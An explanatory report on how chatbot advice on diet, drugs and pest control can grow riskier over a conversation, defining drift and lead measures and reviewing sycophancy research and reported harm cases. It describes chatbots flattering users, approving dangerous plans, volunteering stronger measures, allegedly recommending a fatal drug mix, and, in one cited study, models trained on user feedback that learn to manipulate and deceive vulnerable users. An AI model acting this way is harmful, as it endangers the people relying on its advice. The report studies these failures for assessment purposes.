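# When chatbot advice becomes more extreme over a conversation: diet, medicine and pest control

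## What escalation in chatbot advice means and how to recognise it

Escalation in chatbot advice is a rise, over one or several conversations, in the risk or severity of what a chatbot recommends or approves. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many questions that they might otherwise take to a doctor, a dietitian or a pest-control firm. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that between 5% and 12% of the conversations concerned health, depending on the country.

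In an invented example of escalation, a woman with slightly raised blood pressure asks a chatbot how to eat less salt, and it suggests tasting food before salting it. She finds this easy and asks for something stricter, so it suggests giving up most packaged food. She then asks whether she could cut out salt almost entirely and use a substitute. The chatbot approves and praises her discipline without asking which medicines she takes, though either step can be dangerous for people on some common ones.

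A man finds rat droppings in his garden shed, which stands against the wall of the house. The chatbot recommends sealing the gaps and setting traps, and explains where to put them. When he says the traps have caught nothing and asks whether to move them, it suggests a poison bait from the hardware shop. He buys the bait and asks how to use it. The chatbot also recommends a stronger product, and repeats that recommendation in its next reply. Finally, he asks how long the bait takes to work, and the chatbot proposes gassing the shed.

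News reports often conflate four things that these stories help to separate. One is a single wrong answer, where the first reply is already hazardous and the advice doesn't escalate. Statistics on unsafe advice often can't be used to distinguish this from escalation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who used an AI model as judge, found that about one in five health conversations was high-risk, but they scored each conversation by its worst reply, so one that started out dangerous counts the same as one that gradually became dangerous.

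In the salt conversation, the advice grows more severe because the user asks for stronger measures. The chatbot provides them and fails to object.

In the shed example, the chatbot goes further than the user asked. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, describes the same behaviour in a conversation about vaccine conspiracies. ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials, and then a fake internal denial.

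A chatbot can also become less cautious when the user keeps asking for essentially the same thing. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 three-turn conversations, written with the help of AI models and two physicians, in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to self-treat and keeps asking for help. Across the models, 26.4% of first replies gave guidance the user could act on, compared with 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. The user's aim never changed, but the wording did, and the replies varied widely with it. When the first reply was safe, the second was unsafe 79.9% of the time if the user asked what other patients take, and 21.5% of the time if the user asked about getting the drug from a pharmacy. The study therefore can't show how much of the rise comes from the gentler phrasing and how much from the conversation continuing.

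### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a text. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* describes two stages in building one. The model first learns to make these predictions from a large body of internet text, and the developer then fine-tunes it to narrow its behaviour. Fine-tuning commonly includes training on human feedback, in which people rate replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. People often like agreement, which is one proposed source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

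The program generates each reply from its context, which is all the text it reads beforehand: the user's latest message, the earlier messages, the chatbot's own earlier replies and usually some instructions from the company that the user does not see. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI, defines a turn as one user message and the reply to it. The chatbot's recommendation at turn 3 is therefore part of the context for turn 4. The program also picks each word partly by chance from the likely ones, so the same question in the same context can get different answers. Answers also vary with the version of the model and the conversation history.

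Some of the context a chatbot uses may come from outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved notes about the user, the user's standing instructions, files and connected applications such as email. This can change the tone of its advice. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real use from 38 people and compared replies to requests for personal advice with and without that history. When the context included a memory profile of the user, overly agreeable replies rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. The study did not measure whether the advice became riskier.

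Safeguards are the trained behaviours and filters that make a chatbot refuse, warn or refer the user to a professional. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a model trained to withhold self-harm instructions and separate classifiers that block replies that break the rules. In it, OpenAI also concedes that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows long. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's later claim that an updated model is over 95% reliable in longer and harder conversations. Both statements concern people in distress, so they don't establish how well the safeguards hold up in long conversations about diet or pest control.

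### Drift, lead and the fresh-chat comparison

Suppose raters score every recommendation from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means no appreciable risk, 1 means a trivial risk, 2 means a small risk that ordinary care controls, 3 means a risk that calls for a professional's judgement, 4 means a real chance of serious injury, and 5 means a danger to life. They score the user's proposals on the same scale, and any plan the chatbot approves counts as its advice.

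Drift is the severity of the chatbot's last advice minus that of its first. Lead is the severity of the chatbot's advice at a given turn minus that of the user's proposal at the same turn. A positive lead means the chatbot is pushing the user further rather than following. In the fresh-chat comparison, the same model is given the same question without the earlier conversation, to see how that conversation changed the advice.

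For the six turns in the shed, the scores might run like this:

| Turn | User's proposal | Chatbot's advice | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Drift is 4 − 1 = 3 and the final lead is 4 − 2 = 2. If the man's last question gets advice that scores 2 in a fresh chat, the history added 4 − 2 = 2. The full sequence also shows that the advice score rises first, at turn 3, while he is still asking about traps. The score for his own proposal rises only at turn 4, after the chatbot has brought up poison. Someone who saw only the second half of the conversation would think he had wanted poison all along.

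A longer version of the salt conversation could have the same drift of 3 with a lead of 0 at every turn. If the chatbot's caution fades, the user's proposal might stay at 3 while the advice rises from 0 to 3. The drift would again be 3, but the lead would go from −3 to 0. A single wrong answer might score 4 immediately, with no drift.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) comes closest among published studies to measuring lead. Annotators at Microsoft scored 1,250 prompts and their replies separately on the same scale from 0 to 3. The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Of the 40 replies that were more severe, 32 answered a prompt that scored 0. The 3% does not estimate how often chatbots lead in everyday advice, because the annotators wrote the prompts to cover the scale, the prompts concerned sexual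 content, hate, violence and self-harm, and every exchange ended after one turn.

"Drift" has other technical meanings. In *Drift No More?* (2025), "context drift" is the loss or corruption of information in the text that the model works from. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) uses "alignment drift" for replies that depend less and less on the current message and more on the history. Either can happen without the advice becoming riskier.

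### How far to trust the numbers

The scale is ordinal, so it ranks recommendations without fixing the distances between them. Going from 3 to 4 may matter far more than going from 1 to 2, and a drift of 3 that ends at 5 differs from one that ends at 3. Subtracting scores is only a convenient way to summarise drift, and the result should be reported with the full sequence of scores. Hu and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their main figures by counting only whether severity fell, stayed the same or rose.

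Raters can also disagree. In *TAF-MED*, two physicians chose from only three labels and agreed on 92.2% of 1,200 replies before conferring. Nearly three quarters of their disagreements involved the middle label. A six-level scale leaves more room for disagreement, and a one-point difference can erase a lead of 1.

The severity of advice also depends on who is asking. Fasting poses little risk to most healthy adults but can seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their judge rescore the same replies using what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe in isolation were rated unsafe for that user. A severity score can therefore jump mid-conversation when the user mentions a kidney disease, even if the advice has not changed.

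Researchers differ on how much of a conversation the rater should see. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), the program that scored the replies received a description of the user's situation but not the earlier turns, so that the chatbot's previous conduct would not influence the score for the current reply. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue for assessing the whole dialogue, because the signs of trouble build up across it. Raters can combine the two approaches by scoring each reply separately, with knowledge of the user's situation, and then reading the scores in order.

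One fresh chat is too few for a fresh-chat comparison, because a question that scored 2 on the first try might score 1 or 4 on the next. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) took 180 conversations, none of them on high-stakes medical matters, and had a model answer the last message with and without the earlier messages. By his weighted estimate, 44.7% of the answers differed in a way that could change what the user does. However, he generated only one answer per condition and acknowledges that this does not separate the effect of the history from chance. A sounder comparison uses scores from several fresh chats and from several new replies to the last message of the old conversation. The fresh chats also need to be free of stored memory. In ChatGPT, that means using a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" setting, though OpenAI may still use limited safety-related context in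 rare, high-risk situations.

A last message such as "what else would work?" means little on its own, and deleting the conversation before it removes the user's facts along with the chatbot's suggestions. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) separates the two by keeping all the user's messages and deleting only the chatbot's replies. On 48 mathematics problems that the user revealed piece by piece, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% without its earlier replies in the context and 69% with them. Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%, while a third model's smaller drop could have been chance. The study tested only small models on mathematics, but the same design would work for advice about rats.

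### When a stronger step is justified

Stronger advice is often right when a mild measure has failed, in medicine as in pest control, and a chatbot that could only repeat its first suggestion would be a poor adviser. Escalation is justified by facts about the problem, such as a fair trial of the milder measure that failed, a measurement or a diagnosis. It is not justified by the user's impatience or by the previous reply having already been fairly bold. In the shed example, the move to bait at turn 3 could be defended because the traps had caught nothing, though a careful adviser would first have checked how the man had set them. The move to gas at turn 6 was not justified, because the man had only asked how long bait takes.

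A gap between the answers in the old conversation and the fresh chat does not prove that something went wrong, because the earlier messages may contain facts that should change the answer. *DailySafe* (2026), a set of tests on everyday safety, changed one earlier message in each of 60 cases and left the final request alone. In one case, a driver wants to enter a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance and has given the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the earlier message implied a danger and in 85.0% when it did not, and three other recent models shifted in the same direction. Tannenbaum's judge, also an AI model, rated the answer with the full conversation higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in only 6.0%.

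Conversation history should sometimes make advice milder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after signs of distress. In such a case, the chatbot may well give a riskier answer in a fresh chat than in the original conversation, which would make the history's effect on risk negative.

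### What each kind of evidence can show

Reported cases can establish that somebody ended up with hazardous advice. With a complete transcript, they can also show drift and lead, but they give no rate because nobody counts the conversations that went well. In tests with posed users, a journalist, a researcher or a second program plays the person seeking advice. These tests can measure all three quantities repeatedly, but the script may push harder or less hard than real people do. Studies that alter a model's training or context can test explanations for a drift.

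Records of real conversations come closest to showing how often drift and positive lead occur. Fresh-chat comparisons are harder to make from these records because companies retire models and a transcript may omit what was in stored memory. A transcript also doesn't show the person's state of mind or what they did next. Morrin and colleagues point out that two users can write similar words in very different states. Experiments on people can fill part of this gap by measuring whether the advice changes beliefs and choices. Comparing the advice with that of doctors, dietitians and pest-control advisers helps to judge whether the final severity was warranted, which drift, lead and the fresh-chat comparison do not measure.

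## Reported cases from patients, families and farmers

Many of the best-known reports of harmful chatbot advice are clearer evidence of a dangerous answer than of advice becoming more dangerous over the conversation. A medical journal published one of these reports in August 2025.

### Sodium bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first mentioned no medicines or supplements. His doctors traced his illness to bromide, a chemical relative of the chloride in table salt. Many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide in the early twentieth century, when bromide poisoning, or bromism, may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions.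 Bromism became much rarer after American regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989.

The first blood test wrongly showed too much chloride, because high levels of bromide register as chloride with the hospital's method. Within a day the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3). He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable, without medication, two weeks after he left.

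As he improved, he told the doctors what he had been doing. He had studied nutrition in college and had read that table salt was bad for him. He could only find advice about cutting down on sodium, and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He said he had read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide can replace chloride, but his doctors suspect that the answer was about some other purpose, such as cleaning.

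They never saw the conversation. They infer from the dates that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they point out that nobody can now know what replies he received, because each reply depends on the messages before it. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

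The doctors' fresh chat shows that the model could suggest the substitution in answer to a single question, without any build-up. They didn't have the man's own conversation to compare it with, so the chat can't show what his earlier messages added. They report only one query, to a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how often that model gave such answers or what chatbots say today.

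Some of the strictness came from the man himself. He distilled his own water and kept to a vegetarian diet so restrictive that he was short of vitamins C and B12 and folate. Removing chloride was also his idea. The lead at that turn was 0 if he proposed bromide too and ChatGPT approved it, but positive if he asked for a substitute and ChatGPT suggested bromide. If he asked only a chemistry question, a rater might not count the answer as dietary advice. His conversation may have become stricter step by step, like the invented one about salt, or it may have lasted one turn.

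OpenAI's response doesn't help decide between these. A spokesperson referred the reporter for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* to the company's terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. According to Live Science's later article *Diagnostic dilemma*, the company also said in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

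### Sam Nelson's questions about drugs

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott allege escalation much more directly in a lawsuit over the death of their son, Sam Nelson. Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. The following account of his conversations is their allegation.

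Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023, while he was in high school, for homework and computer problems. When he started asking about safe drug use, it initially refused to answer, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* reports that the complaint describes ChatGPT in later conversations as a "drug coach" that repeatedly advised him on combinations, doses and ways to get a stronger high. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, his parents' lawyers say it encouraged "increasingly dangerous behaviors" over several months.

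On the day he died, Nelson had taken kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and felt sick. The suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for the nausea. It attributes his death to the combination of kratom, Xanax and alcohol, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that ChatGPT "actively recommended" the mixture and suggested a third drug to add.

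If all this is accurate, the drift was as large as the scale allows, from 0 for a refusal to 5 for advice that leads to a fatal overdose. The lead can't be determined without the messages from that day, in order. The lawyers' description, "actively recommended", implies that ChatGPT brought up the Xanax, which would make the lead positive. But if Nelson wrote that he was thinking of taking Xanax and ChatGPT told him to go ahead, the lead would be 0, though the advice would be just as dangerous.

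Even if the drift were proven, its cause would be uncertain, because the model changed over the same period. In their complaint, the parents blame GPT-4o for the drug combinations, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so if ChatGPT's refusals date from 2023, they came from an earlier model. GPT-4o also changed during the following year, and OpenAI withdrew one update in spring 2025 because it was too agreeable. Nelson's questions presumably changed as well.

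As part of their explanation, Nelson's parents allege that OpenAI knowingly weakened the safeguards in newer versions of its model to keep users engaged. A model with weaker safeguards might give the same advice to a stranger in its first reply. If that is what happened, Nelson's long history with ChatGPT mattered less than which version he was using. Both could have contributed, and a court can find a product defective without determining how much each did.

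As an invented example, suppose that his last question, asked in a fresh chat, drew advice that scored 0 from the 2023 model and 3 from GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o's advice scored 5 with his full history. The change of model would then account for 3 of the 5 points and his history for the other 2. A real test would need the two old models and whatever ChatGPT had stored about him, which OpenAI is best placed to supply.

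Months of messages about mixing drugs and alcohol are a reason for an adviser to become more careful. Turner-Scott said in a statement that ChatGPT "ignored the increasing risk" her son faced. On that view, the failure would be serious even if GPT-4o had given strangers the same advice, because it had information about him that a stranger's first message would lack.

The parents also claim that Nelson would still be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming, CBS News reports in *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. A transcript alone can't establish this, because it doesn't show what he would have done after a refusal. The parents are seeking damages and have asked the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026.

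### The sesame field in Chuzhou

A 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu, from Chuzhou in Anhui, China, lost his whole sesame crop in July 2026 after spraying it according to a chatbot's plan. A Litchi News reporter read his conversations with the app, and the news site 凤凰网 carried the report as *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026).

Wu had started using the app more than a year earlier. He told the reporter that he asked it everything, including when to spray and fertilise, and found the answers fairly thorough. He only half believed them at first but came to follow them completely. On 10 July he asked how to deal with weeds and pests in his sesame. The app produced a full plan for spraying by drone, with two herbicides and two insecticides. He sprayed the entire field of 150 mu (10 hectares, or about 25 acres). The next day the weeds were dying, but the sesame was dying faster. IT之家's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎*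 (2026) puts the expected loss at about 150,000 yuan.

One of the herbicides, fomesafen, is used on soybeans to kill broad-leaved weeds. Sesame is also broad-leaved, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* points out. When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, it named fomesafen as the cause. The model could evidently connect the product with the damage, although by then Wu had said in his question that the sesame had died.

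This case looks like a single wrong answer after many useful ones. The app gave apparently sound advice for a year, then recommended spraying fomesafen, which destroyed the field. Subtracting scores on a scale adapted to crop losses would give a positive drift, but that would be misleading because the questions were about different jobs. Advice on when to fertilise isn't a milder version of advice to spray fomesafen, and nothing in the report suggests that the app moved gradually towards harsher chemicals.

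Wu's trust in the chatbot grew, and he didn't consult a technician before he sprayed. Growing trust alone can make a chatbot more dangerous. Suppose one answer in a hundred is badly wrong, and a farmer catches every mistake by checking each answer with a dealer. If he stops checking after a year, his risk per question rises from zero to one in a hundred, even though the advice hasn't changed.

The lead was probably positive, since Wu is not reported to have proposed any product and the app chose the one that killed his crop. But accounts differ on whether Wu or the app first suggested using a drone. In The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026), drone spraying is part of the app's plan. In OKdiario's *Un agricultor pierde 10 hectáreas de sésamo tras seguir una receta* (2026), Wu first asked about weeds and pests and then asked the app to adapt its solution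 for a drone.

A technician told Litchi News that some crops other than soybeans tolerate the herbicide fomesafen if the grower aims it at the weeds, but that spraying a whole field of them will kill the crop. If Wu asked for a drone, part of the hazard came from his request, and the app's failure was to go along with it without changing the product. If the app suggested the drone, it chose both the product and the spraying method. The reporter saw the record that would show who suggested the drone, but the published accounts don't reproduce it.

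The app displayed a small-print warning at the top of the chat that AI output may contain errors and should be checked, but Wu had never noticed it. He complained that the app never told him to be careful, and said that one such sentence would have prevented the loss. A warning about fomesafen and sesame within the plan might well have worked better than the general one, but his claim, made after he lost the crop, is weak evidence of that.

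Customer service for the app told Litchi News that the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet, and that staff would look for the source of the mistake. If a bad web page caused the mistake, a new chat could have given the same plan, and Wu's year of earlier conversations would be irrelevant. The reports don't mention anyone asking the same question in a new chat. 凤凰网 doesn't name the app. 百姓关注, an account run by a public television channel in Guizhou, identifies it as the Chinese chatbot Doubao in *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), but doesn't give a version.

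Retellings of the story also introduced errors. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, turns 150 mu into 150 acres, making the field six times too large. The entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Tom's Hardware, which relied on a machine translation of a Taiwanese report, calls the herbicide "flusulfasulfaether". Neither mistake affects the question of drift or lead, but retellings can just as easily lose the order of the messages, which does affect it.

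### A baby's milk, a mushroom and a hemlock plant

In another case involving Doubao, nobody has produced the chat. In May 2026 a couple in Nanning, in southern China, said they had followed its advice to give their month-old baby a small, fixed amount of milk at each feed. The baby kept crying and older relatives urged them to offer more, but they kept to the figure. Zeng Guixiang, a doctor at the local maternity and children's hospital, found that the baby had hardly gained weight and was getting far less milk than it needed. HK01's *家長跟豆包AI建議每餐餵嬰兒60ml奶* reports this account and the company's reply.

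Doubao's operators disputed the account. They said that in repeated tests the chatbot normally didn't recommend that amount, gave a daily total, and told parents to watch the baby's reactions and consult a doctor. They also objected that the family had not shown the hospital the conversation, so nobody could reconstruct the question, the context or the full answer. The company then called it a rumour that the parents had fed the baby this amount per day, although the original report had said per feed.

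The doctor can confirm how the parents fed the baby but has no independent knowledge of what the chatbot told them. The company's tests provide a rough comparison with fresh chats, but they show only how Doubao usually responds to the company's own wording of the question. They can't rule out an unusual reply or a misunderstanding that developed over several messages. We don't know whether the advice became more extreme during the conversation or, if it did, who led the change. Whether the chatbot gave the bad advice at all is also disputed.

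Eight days after that reply, the company was able to quote from the chat in a different case. A Doubao user had photographed mushrooms picked in a residential compound, eaten them and suffered acute kidney failure. 星島頭條's *豆包錯認雞脾菇* (2026) reports that Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, acknowledged that Doubao had identified the mushrooms as an edible species. He said Doubao had also warned that this species is very easily confused with a highly poisonous one, that a photograph can't rule out a toxic lookalike, and that the user should not eat the mushrooms if they were wild.

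On that evidence, the chatbot misidentified the mushrooms but gave the right advice, and the user acted on the misidentification. The case shows neither drift nor positive lead. If the user had proposed eating the mushrooms, the lead was negative, because the reply was more cautious than the plan. However, the quotations come from the company and don't show whether the user wrote anything further or, if so, how Doubao replied.

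A plant identification case from January 2026 comes closer to testing how a conversation affects advice. In one chat, the chatbot repeatedly reassured the user about poison hemlock, which can kill a person who eats it. In another, it gave the correct warning. The second chat served as an unplanned comparison with a fresh chat. The result is consistent with an early misidentification staying in the context and later answers agreeing with it.

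With only two chats, though, the answers may have differed by chance, or because the photograph, wording or stored memories differed. The first reassurance was also as dangerous as the last, so the advice did not drift. If the user kept asking because of doubts about the plant, the lead was positive.

Only Wu's case involves pest control, and it concerned a commercial crop. The shed conversation is an invented example, and none of these accounts describes a chatbot leading a real household from traps to poison or from one insecticide to a stronger one.

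### What the cases can't show

These cases can't show how often chatbot advice goes wrong, because nobody counts the conversations that ended well or the bad answers that users checked in time. Some users take bad advice to a doctor, and those visits rarely become news. A resident writing on a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog describes a patient who arrived with a chatbot's dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The resident thought the chatbot lacked the clinical context to interpret the result, but credited it with getting the patient to look at the results and ask about them.

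The cases also don't show how many of these injuries would have happened without a chatbot. People got bromide poisoning before chatbots existed, and Eichenberger and colleagues cite other recent cases caused by dietary supplements, sedatives and excessive use of a cough medicine. Showing that chatbots have made such poisonings more common would require comparing how often they occur among similar people who do and don't ask chatbots for advice.

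Choosing conversations by their bad endings also makes advice appear to escalate when it doesn't. If a chatbot's replies score 4 at random 1% of the time and 1 otherwise, about 100 of 10,000 conversations will end with a 4. In about 99 of those 100, the first reply scored 1, so the drift is 3. A journalist who hears only about the harmful endings will find escalation almost every time. Roughly as many conversations begin at 4 and end at 1, but those users have much less reason to contact a journalist. The average drift over all 10,000 conversations is about zero.

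A steady climb over many replies is harder to explain by chance than a single jump at the end, so the full sequence of Nelson's conversations is important. If ChatGPT's replies became a little more permissive month after month, chance would be a poor explanation, though a series of model updates could still explain the change well. If ChatGPT alternated between refusing and helping until the last day, the contrast between its first and last replies would be weaker evidence of a trend.

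The people who hold the records usually have a stake in how others read them. In Nelson's case, the public account of the chats comes from a complaint written to win a lawsuit. Douyin Group quoted the warnings that supported its position on the mushrooms. A Litchi News reporter, who was an outsider, read Wu's conversations, but readers of the report still get a summary. This selection matters even if everyone involved is honest, because who led a conversation depends on exactly who proposed a step first, and a summary often leaves that out.

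Hindsight affects how people read even a complete record. In the bromide case, the laboratory results pointed to bromism only once the doctors learned of the man's long exposure, according to Psychiatric Times (2025), yet the connection now seems obvious. Someone who reads a transcript knowing that the user died will notice danger in replies that might have looked ordinary at the time. Raters could guard against this by scoring the replies without knowing the outcome, in a set that also includes conversations that ended well.

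Reporters and lawyers also influence which cases become public. Reporters have reason to prefer stories in which the AI is new and the harm is easy to describe. Psychiatric Times argues that the hallucinations in the bromide case were more relevant to psychiatrists than the chatbot, although the chatbot got the attention. Lawyers need a serious injury and a defendant who can pay, and saved conversations make a client's case stronger. Slow, undramatic harm from advice about diets or household sprays is therefore probably missing from the record, even if it is common.

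In the table, "unknown" means that the surviving record can't settle the point.

| Case | What happened | Surviving record | Model | Drift | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide | Man replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and spent three weeks in hospital | His own account and medical results; no chat log | ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, inferred from dates | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sam Nelson | Student died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT allegedly recommended | Chats as described in his parents' complaint | GPT-4o for the later advice; probably an earlier model for the refusals | Alleged, but confounded by the change of model | Alleged on the last day |
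| Chuzhou farmer | Sesame crop died after whole-field spraying with a soybean herbicide | Chat record seen by a reporter and published in summary | Doubao, according to one outlet; version unknown | Not shown; one wrong answer after a year of useful ones | Probably positive for the product; disputed for the drone |
| Underfed baby | Parents gave too little milk, they said on Doubao's advice | Parents' account and a doctor's findings; no chat log | Doubao; version unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
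| Mushroom | User ate a misidentified mushroom and suffered kidney failure | Quotations released by the company | Doubao; version unknown | Not shown | Not positive; the reply advised against eating wild mushrooms |
| Hemlock | One chat repeatedly gave reassurance and another gave the correct warning | Account of the two chats | Not established | None; the same error repeated | Positive if the user was voicing doubts |

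## Proposed explanations for why the advice gets riskier

The reported cases can't show why advice would grow riskier. An explanation has to account for a change during the conversation. Much of the research on chatbots explains why a model agrees too readily, but not why it would agree to more at turn 10 than at turn 1.

### Training for approval

Developers train a model using ratings from several sources, which they call reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Users usually like correct answers, but a woman determined to give up salt may prefer a reply that congratulates her to one that asks about her medicines.

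In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically how such a preference affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters choose one over the other. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with a mistaken user over replies that correct the mistake, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. In the idealised version of the next step, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring replies, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

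Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose the agreeing reply in 73% of these comparisons. Under the usual formula, the score gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If the model previously agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time, it now agrees 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7) = 54% of the time with β at 1, and 76% with β at 2. A model that previously agreed only 1% of the time would move to just under 3% with β at 1. The shift is therefore much larger on questions where the model gave mixed answers than on those it already answered correctly almost every time. Questions about whether a stricter diet is sensible probably get mixed answers more often than questions about plain poisons.

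Shapira and colleagues then checked how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, writing more replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. So the scores favoured correcting the user on most questions. These results don't show how often the scores would favour agreeing with a plan to fast or to spray pesticide.

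Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on bad user feedback can teach a model to give harmful advice. They took a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other programs. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded replies that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them and advising them on how to do it. In another setting, the users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and more of the users went ahead.

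In this report's terms, the therapy chatbot had a lead of about 0 because it approved what users already wanted. The other chatbot had a positive lead because it pushed undecided users toward the harmful choice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the second setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users always had a good experience after making that choice and so rated the chatbot highly.

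They also tested the therapy chatbot with a more realistic mix of users, in which only 2% rewarded harmful support. The model received a short description of each user's character, and it learned to give harmful support to the 2% and proper advice to the others. It still scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy. Chatbots with memory could learn to target users in the same way, since a stored profile might contain similar cues.

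But these replies became more extreme from one round of training to the next, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. The experiment shows that ratings can cause a model to give dangerous advice, but it doesn't show the advice escalating over a conversation with a particular user.

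The best-known example outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw four days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

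Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. This is good evidence that short-term approval can hide a problem. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI made several changes at once and hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of each.

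Ratings from users may be more biased towards agreement than ratings from paid strangers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person often holds the mistaken belief in question. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are collected this way, but the conjecture has not been tested.

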